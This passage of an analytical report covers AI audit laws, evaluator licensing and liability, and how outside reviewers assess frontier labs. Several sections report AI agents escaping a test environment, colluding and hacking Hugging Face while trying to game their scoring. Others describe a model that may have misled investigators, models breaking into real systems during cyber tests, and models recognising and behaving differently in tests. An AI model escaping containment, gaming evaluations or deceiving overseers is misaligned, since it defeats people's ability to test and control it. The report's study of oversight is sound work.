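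In Abbott's terms, California has given accountants a head start in a contest over jurisdiction. SB 813, a companion law passed on the same day, may help them further because its definition of a covered audit changed. One version of the bill defined it as an assessment of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security, which would require people who can test the system. The final text of both laws refers instead to "internal controls, processes, or systems", according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and accountants have assessed internal controls for decades.

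The legislative record shows accountants' growing role in the debate, though it doesn't establish that they asked for this change. In July 2026 the Assembly committee proposed that a planned state commission include an accountant with experience of AI assurance and consider the standards of professional accountancy bodies. The AICPA also has a joint offering with AIUC, a start-up that works on insurance and standards for AI agents, which could give accountants some of the technical content they lack.

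Evaluation laboratories could respond by subcontracting for the accountants, which the Illinois law allows. The accounting firm would sign the report and the laboratory would supply the tests. This might combine the strengths of both, but the accounting firm would control the contract and decide how much testing to buy.

### From legal protection to evidence in court

SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organization" (IVO), for AI auditors with particular expertise. The March 2025 version of the bill would instead have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025).

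The committee called this "near total immunity" and objected that it would protect companies that used a certified system as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in the certified software of its self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one kills a pedestrian, the family can't hold the company or the developer liable for negligence. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and estimated that only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify.

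McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to weaken the protection, and later versions removed it.

| Version | Effect on a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Certification creates a presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
| Law of September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

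Suppose Tern's software fails to recognise a heart attack in a badly spelled message, and the patient can prove that Tern's managers knew about the weakness. Under the first version, a certificate would have defeated her claim, because carelessness isn't intentional misconduct. Under the second, her evidence could have overcome the presumption in Tern's favour. Under the final law, Tern can tell the court about its audit, and her lawyer can reply that the auditor tested only clear, well-spelled messages.

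The final wording may not change much. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the original bill, told the committee that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards. But the law makes clear that a court may hear about an audit without having to defer to it. Gray had similarly wanted the FTC to say that a favourable assessment was no defence. Under the law, an audit is worth buying only if it would stand up to a hostile lawyer's questions, which gives companies some reason to choose a careful auditor.

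By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess the risks of an AI system, have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records and weak cybersecurity.

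Designation could mean more than registration, because the agency has to judge an auditor's expertise instead of just publishing what the auditor says about itself. It is also the part of California's scheme that best suits model testers. But no company has to hire an IVO, and the law gives no legal protection to those that do. Demand will depend on whether customers, insurers and courts value the designation.

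### The objections from business

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, its representative told legislators that the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would produce poor audits and "breed distrust". In a joint letter with TechNet and two other trade groups, the Chamber called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The groups wanted auditors to hold professional credentials, owe a duty of confidentiality and face legal consequences for misconduct or negligence.

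The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that supported the bill, replied that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. It called AB 1405 "a good first step". The comparison is only partly convincing, because accountants, unlike AI auditors, have agreed criteria for whether accounts are accurate. Still, the final law added conduct rules and a way to remove bad auditors, which answered some of the Chamber's criticism.

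The version of SB 813 before the Assembly in July 2026 would have created a commission to write safety standards at two levels, a minimum for legal compliance and an advanced one for developers that wanted to go further. The Chamber objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet warned that states would adopt conflicting rules, and pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

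Supporters thought a permanent commission was the bill's main strength. The Alliance for Secure AI argued that technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect, while a commission could keep its standards up to date. McNerney argued similarly for standards written by independent experts. But amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards. The Government Operations Agency must still convene working groups, which will include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency doesn't have to write a standard for testing models.

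Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, welcomed those amendments but still opposed the bill. It argued that California was designating auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit. It also thought the criteria for IVOs were too weak, because the bill didn't require minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. The alliance preferred international standards, and risk management programmes and impact assessments carried out by the companies themselves.

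The complaint about weak criteria is fair, although the agency can still set stricter ones before 2028. The preference for impact assessments is less persuasive, because privacy teams complete hundreds of them without showing that the assessments change many products. A company's own assessment also can't replace an outside check.

The alliance's most specific objection was that if courts must treat an audit as relevant, companies may feel obliged to buy one in case a lawyer later asks why they didn't. The alliance wanted the law to stop lawyers from mentioning the lack of an audit, but the final version refers only to the fact that an audit took place and includes no such ban. The law also refers to audits under a standard "identified under this chapter" without explaining how the state identifies one, so judges may have to work that out.

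The Chamber objected to a register because auditors had no settled professional standards, and the software alliance objected to building a framework for auditors before the state required audits. Both objections are reasonable, but a legislature that accepted both would have nowhere to start. California chose to begin with the auditors. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

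### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its title uses "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

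On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also set a January date for board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

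The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due. The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, so a company could meet its promise by hiring an accounting firm to review its procedures or a laboratory to test its models. The public might not realise how different these two checks are.

Nobody can fine a company merely for missing a deadline in a voluntary accord. The FTC might be able to act against a company that publicly and falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, because the agency's early privacy cases rested on similar broken promises. In Illinois, a developer can meet the state's requirements by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict and requires independent audits. The accord probably doesn't qualify, because it doesn't require anything.

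There are also reports of a planned industry standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules for brokers, examines them and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI version could set the qualifications that the accord leaves out. But FINRA has power because most brokers can't do business without belonging to it. An AI body that companies could leave at will would have much less influence over them.

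### Whether to license evaluators

Proposals in Washington differ on whether evaluators should need government permission to work. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create a federal centre to license IVOs, set their qualifications and discipline them. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it access to staff, records and unredacted documents. The IVO would assess whether the developer followed its safety plan and, unlike the Illinois audit, whether the plan was adequate.

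Anthropic published its own framework in the same month. It would require developers to work with a qualified independent evaluator, who would have access to their most capable models and publish a review of their risk reports. The evaluator could disagree openly with the developer's estimate of the danger. Anthropic suggested only that the government explore licensing. It also proposed public or pooled funding, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on one developer for their income.

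A later bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Without licences, a new laboratory with an unusual method could start work at once, but developers would keep much of their freedom to choose an undemanding evaluator. Licensing would limit that freedom, though the government would first have to decide what a competent evaluator needs to know. British officials concluded in 2025 that the field was too young for a professional standard. Virginia has taken the slower route of studying licensing under HB 797.

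A provisional licence might be a reasonable compromise. The government could start by requiring auditors to be independent, publish their methods and handle confidential material securely, then add technical exams once evaluators agree on what to test.

As of December 2026, the main rules and proposals stand as follows.

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary |
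| 1 January 2027 | Illinois law takes effect, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Compulsory |
| January 2027 | Control standards and board reviews under the White House accord | Voluntary |
| 1 January 2028 | Yearly independent audits of large frontier developers in Illinois | Compulsory |
| 1 January 2028 | California publishes its criteria for IVOs | Compulsory for the state; voluntary for auditors and developers |
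| 1 January 2029 | Registration of anyone who sells or conducts covered AI audits in California | Compulsory |
| No date | Licensing of auditors in Virginia | Under study |
| No date | Federal licences for IVOs and audits twice a year, under the Great American AI Act | Proposed |
| No date | Independent evaluators without licences, under Anthropic's bill | Proposed |
| No date | Industry standards body modelled on FINRA | Proposed |

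## Liability after the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Privacy staff gained standing partly because regulators could fine their employers, and Meta's privacy teams grew most after it paid a $5 billion penalty. In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California has sued OpenAI over the break-in, but no court has ruled, and the outcome depends largely on laws that were not written with AI agents in mind.

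### How METR came to investigate

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, about a week later METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, urged AI companies to log such incidents. It also urged them to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. OpenAI asked METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to analyse the break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

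Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they questioned how it had selected the data and pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test so that they could cheat.

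METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates under review and could remove any non-public information from the report. It also limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. The investigators stand by their findings, but they admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

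The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

The agreed scope matters more for liability. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, lists what the agreement left out: whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. A court would want to know all of these. METR's report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI was careless.

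A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and contrasted them with the access given to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the U.S. agency that investigates plane crashes.

| | METR at OpenAI | NTSB after a plane crash |
|---|---|---|
| Why it starts | The company's invitation | Federal law |
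| Evidence | What the company agrees to share | What the agency needs, by subpoena if necessary |
| Question | How the agents behaved between set dates | What probably caused the crash |
| Control of the report | The company can remove non-public information | The agency, within limits such as trade-secret law |
| Use in lawsuits | No special rule | Courts can't admit the board's report in a suit for damages |

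The NTSB's rule on lawsuits makes it easier for an airline to be candid. Victims' lawyers can still use the investigators' factual findings, but they have to prove fault themselves. METR's work has no such protection, which gives the next company a reason to keep investigators out. A law on AI incidents could follow the NTSB's arrangement by requiring companies to give investigators access and limiting how plaintiffs can use the investigators' conclusions.

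For now, compulsory inquiries come from state attorneys general. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over its safeguards in August 2026 (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded information (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sent subpoenas too, and complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. METR may have seen more of the raw evidence than California did, even though it had no power to demand any.

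### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that are not specific to AI. The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state stop conduct that substantially and unreasonably interferes with rights the public shares. Privacy enforcement has used similar arguments. In May, Bonta sued the genetic-testing company formerly called 23andMe for failing to protect customers' data and misleading them about it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ DNA Data* (2026).

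The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively but deliberately removed or omitted protections while testing them. OpenAI had told the public that it ran such tests under strict control. According to the complaint, the company broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

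The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and METR's timeline gives that claim some support. Agents obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI began a security investigation and paused some evaluations while it dealt with the weakness. The tests that led to the attack started within days. OpenAI can argue that it found a fault and acted on it, but the state can reply that OpenAI knew by then what its agents might attempt and should have watched the next group more closely.

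*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is also seeking damages, but the complaint's title mentions only civil penalties and court-ordered remedies.

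The penalties are hard to predict, as they were for Facebook. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a judge counts violations. The maximum would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, if the judge counted one for each of 80 incidents, but $2.5 billion if the judge counted one for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading promise about safety.

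OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and cooperated with the attorney general. The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

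The case has barely begun. Bonta was explaining the allegations in his newsletter a week after filing it, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court. OpenAI could then ask the judge to dismiss the suit by arguing that the alleged facts, even if true, don't amount to a nuisance or an unfair business practice.

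### What someone suing for negligence must prove

The two laws in California's complaint don't require the state to prove negligence. Florida included a negligence claim when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A company would probably also claim negligence if it sued over damage an AI agent did to its computers.

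Suppose agents escape from a laboratory's test and corrupt the records of a small web-hosting company, which spends $2 million restoring them. To win, the hosting company must prove four things:

- **Duty.** The laboratory had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm. Courts are more willing to find one when the harm was foreseeable, but they are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. The hosting company would therefore argue that corrupted records are damaged property.
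- **Breach.** The laboratory did less than a reasonable laboratory would have done.
- **Causation.** Better precautions would probably have prevented the damage.
- **Loss.** The hosting company actually suffered the $2 million loss.

Causation can be difficult to prove when experts don't fully understand why a model acted as it did. But a plaintiff doesn't have to explain that if a missing precaution would have stopped the model. For example, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol to measure the model's hacking ability. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though they hadn't investigated this.

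An accepted professional standard would make breach much easier to judge. Suppose evaluators had agreed that any test of hacking agents must be cut off from the internet and that a person must check every alarm within an hour. The hosting company's lawyer could show the court that standard, along with a log in which nobody had checked an alarm for two days. A laboratory that had followed the standard could cite it as evidence of reasonable care. California's SB 813 gives AI audits a similar role, as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Without a standard, each side hires experts to say what they would have done, and a jury must choose between them.

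Following common practice isn't always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, but most other owners didn't supply radios either. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Pusateri's point about other laboratories would be a weak answer to a negligence claim, because a court could decide that the whole industry had been careless. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

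Courts usually treat recognised professions more generously. They compare a doctor or an accountant with competent colleagues, and normally need an expert from the same field to say what those colleagues would have done. If courts treated AI evaluators this way, a careful evaluator could defend herself even when a test missed something. But low professional standards could also protect evaluators who missed what an outsider would consider obvious.

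A company's own written rules are a less reliable guide. If OpenAI did break its own policies, as California alleges, a plaintiff could use this as evidence of carelessness. A laboratory with no policy would avoid that accusation, so companies have some reason to keep their promises vague. A standard written by outsiders would reduce that incentive.

### Product liability in America and Europe

Under strict product liability, a victim has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a strict liability claim alongside one for negligence. One obstacle is that plaintiffs usually have to identify a fault in the design. An article in the National Law Review explains that developers may argue that nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming. In the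 Daily Journal article *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, law professor Robin Feldman said that a court would weigh the alleged defect against the effect of fixing it.

Strict liability is also a poor fit for the break-in at Hugging Face because it generally applies to products that a business supplies to others. The model that did most of the hacking was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

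In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate law for careless conduct involving AI, the AI liability directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission said in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. Victims who want to prove negligence must therefore rely on the ordinary law of each member state.

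The EU's revised directive on defective products covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. If Tern's software failed to recognise a heart attack, a patient in Spain could sue Tern without proving that it had been careless. The court could order Tern to disclose evidence and presume a defect if Tern refused. It could also presume a defect if the patient showed that one was likely but the technology made it excessively difficult to prove.

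The directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not for property or data they use only for work.

Developers usually have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. AI assurance therefore has a practical role in product liability. If evaluators routinely tested medical software with badly spelled messages, Tern would find it hard to argue that the weakness was undiscoverable. Companies might then pay for better tests to avoid liability, even if no law required them to hire an auditor.

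### What insurers will cover

Insurance could also give safety staff more influence. A manager who ignores an engineer's advice to isolate a test might listen if the company would otherwise lose its insurance. But an insurer can only set that condition if it is willing to cover the risk.

Many ordinary business policies didn't mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered the harm it caused. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. An insurer that adopts one doesn't have to judge whether its customer's safeguards are good. Other insurers sell specialised cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London backed a policy from Armilla, a start-up, for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. These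 insurers have more reason to pay for evaluations, because they need to know how often a system fails to set a price.

Frontier models are harder to insure than one shop's chatbot. Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate the cost, and the models change quickly. Many losses could also occur at once. If 10,000 companies build products on the same model and it develops a serious fault, an insurer that covers 1,000 of them could receive 1,000 claims in a week.

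Insurance also won't cover OpenAI if California wins penalties, because state law forbids insurers to pay fines, penalties or restitution in an unfair-competition case brought by the attorney general. This ban makes the lawsuit a stronger deterrent, but it also leaves insurers no reason to check whether a laboratory is likely to incur such a penalty.

### What an auditor would owe to people who relied on a report

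The Illinois and California laws set no fines for careless auditors, so someone harmed by a bad AI audit would depend mainly on general law. The most developed comparison is the liability of accountants.

An accountant's client can sue for breach of contract or negligence, but other people who read the accounts find it much harder to sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (New York, 1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". California's leading case is *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), which involved investors who lost money in Osborne, a computer maker that went bankrupt after the accounting firm Arthur Young approved its accounts. A jury found the firm negligent, but the California Supreme Court decided that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client. Other readers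 can sue over a careless misstatement if the auditor knew that the report was meant to influence them or a limited group that includes them. Anyone the auditor intended to deceive can sue for fraud.

Suppose an auditor carelessly reports that Tern's software catches 98% of emergencies, and clinics then spend money replacing the software. Under the *Bily* rule, Tern could sue the auditor, and so could a chain of clinics if the auditor knew Tern had ordered the report for that chain. A clinic that only found the report on Tern's website probably couldn't.

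The court in *Bily* reasoned partly that the client controls the accounts and that investors can do their own research or hire their own accountant. That argument is weaker for AI because, although a clinic can test Tern's software, hardly anyone outside a frontier laboratory can examine its unreleased models. Yet under a rule like the one in *Bily*, most readers of the audit reports that Illinois will make developers publish would have no claim for financial loss. An Illinois statute already protects licensed accountants from some claims by people who aren't their clients. A laboratory that tests models couldn't rely on that statute, which gives accounting firms another advantage in this market.

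Courts are more willing to help people who suffer physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* magazine seal. A California appeals court allowed her to sue its publisher, which had neither made nor sold the shoes, for carelessly endorsing them. American law also recognises claims for "negligent undertaking", which means carelessly performing a service meant to protect others. A patient whose heart attack Tern's software missed could therefore have a better claim against the auditor than the clinic would have for its lost money.

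The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* relies more on reputation. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving fraudulent accounts from the energy company Enron. But the collapse followed a criminal conviction for obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. PwC, by contrast, remained one of the world's largest accounting firms after its favourable reports on Facebook.

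Under unlimited liability, a non-profit like METR might refuse to examine the most dangerous models, because it couldn't pay a billion-dollar judgment. A reasonable starting point would be to let identified readers recover financial losses up to a fixed limit, let people injured because of a careless audit sue for their full losses, and require auditors to carry insurance. Auditors would then have good reason to state plainly what they couldn't check, as METR did when it wrote that it had relied on AI agents that might have misled it.

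## What an outside review of a frontier laboratory can establish

METR's investigation at OpenAI described what agents had done between set dates. Laboratories also ask METR to judge whether their models could cause a catastrophe, which is harder. In October 2026, METR published a judgement of this kind, which found that Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low but that its evidence wasn't good enough to show it.

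### Eight claims and a low risk

The conclusion under review comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One section covers whether misaligned models could do catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings. It deals mainly with models that work inside Anthropic, which the company considers more likely to cause a catastrophe than models used by its customers. Anthropic rated the risk "low" as of July 2026, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

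Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed, and that the misalignment it knows about would do little damage. It considers severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour very unlikely, partly because its tests would probably have revealed it. If it existed anyway, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Other claims cover misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, sabotage that someone deliberately trains into a model, and whether the company has thought of all the important dangers.

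Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged whether the evidence supported the conclusion and did no new testing for the review. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

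Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

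The reason for a risk rating matters as much as the rating itself, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that safeguards fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1%. If the next model is much more capable and the 1% becomes 50%, the risk rises to 5%, although alignment and safeguards are no worse than before. A reviewer who rates the risk as low because the model's capabilities are limited therefore has to repeat the review whenever capabilities improve.

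METR had reached similar verdicts before.

| METR's review | What METR saw | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Drafts, internal material, written answers, interviews | Agreed that risk was very low |
| May 2026, automated research | The report and other private material | Agreed that risk was very low; evidence inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal report only | Agreed that risk was low; evidence far from adequate |
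| November 2026, automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Agreed that risk was low; a warning threshold may have been crossed |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) was the first of the series. In the May 2026 review, METR (2026) assessed the risk that a model could take over research and development in some field. It found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a major field.

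Outside reviewers can establish quite a lot about a company's reasoning. They can catch a miscounted survey, notice that private examples contradict a public impression, and identify the claim on which a conclusion most depends. They can also check procedures. For example, Anthropic disclosed in August that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons had not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. An auditor with a list of the platforms and the filters' logs could find a gap like this without knowing anything about alignment. Judging whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested is a different kind of task.

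### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose evaluators give a model 3,000 chances to sabotage a colleague's code, and it never does so. If the probability of sabotage is p on each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The evaluators want the highest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time, so they set this expression equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p the solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 clean trials, the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

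A limit of one failure in a thousand tasks may not be low enough. A model that performs a million tasks a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still be within that limit. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the evaluators would need three million trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent. If the evaluators wrote only 30 scenarios and ran each of them 100 times, they have learned mostly about those 30. Treating each scenario as a single trial gives an upper limit of about 10% on the share of scenarios in which the model would misbehave. If the evaluators' scoring software recognises only half of all sabotage, a limit of 0.1% doubles to 0.2%.

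Most importantly, the limit applies only to situations like those in the test. An engineer can test 3,000 bolts picked at random from those a factory will sell, but nobody can pick at random from the situations in which a model will be used next year. Unlike a bolt, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

Failures are much easier to interpret than clean runs, because one failure proves that a model is capable of a behaviour, while no number of clean runs can prove that it isn't. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, and if the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions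 was probably between 10% and 36%. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which it no longer does in such tests, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off, so the result is a poor estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

### When a model recognises the test

Suppose the model in the sabotage test sometimes recognises that it is being tested, and always behaves well in those trials. Then only the trials it didn't recognise as tests are evidence about how it will behave in real work, so the 3,000 clean results support a much weaker conclusion.

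| Share of tests the model recognises | Informative trials | Limit on failure rate in real work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | about 10% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

The evaluators usually don't know which row applies. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

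In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which ones came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the result doesn't show how often models would consider the question unprompted.

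In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen that idea, and more common when they removed it. The researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the test.

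Both studies used models that are now far behind the best ones, and newer models are probably no worse at recognizing tests. Anthropic treats this awareness as an open problem. In February 2026, its *Sabotage Risk Report* discussed awareness of tests as part of the case that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't undermine the company's alignment assessment. By August, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its argument that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

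Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how OpenAI would score them. A model can also be wrong about what is a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during hacking evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them real access. So evaluators can't assume that test results are always too favourable and correct for that.

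More realistic tests help for a while. An evaluator can copy real tasks from a company's records, remove obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names, and check whether another model can still distinguish the copies from the originals. But a realistic test of whether a model would help seize power requires a situation in which it appears able to do so, and such situations are rare in real work.

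### Looking inside the model

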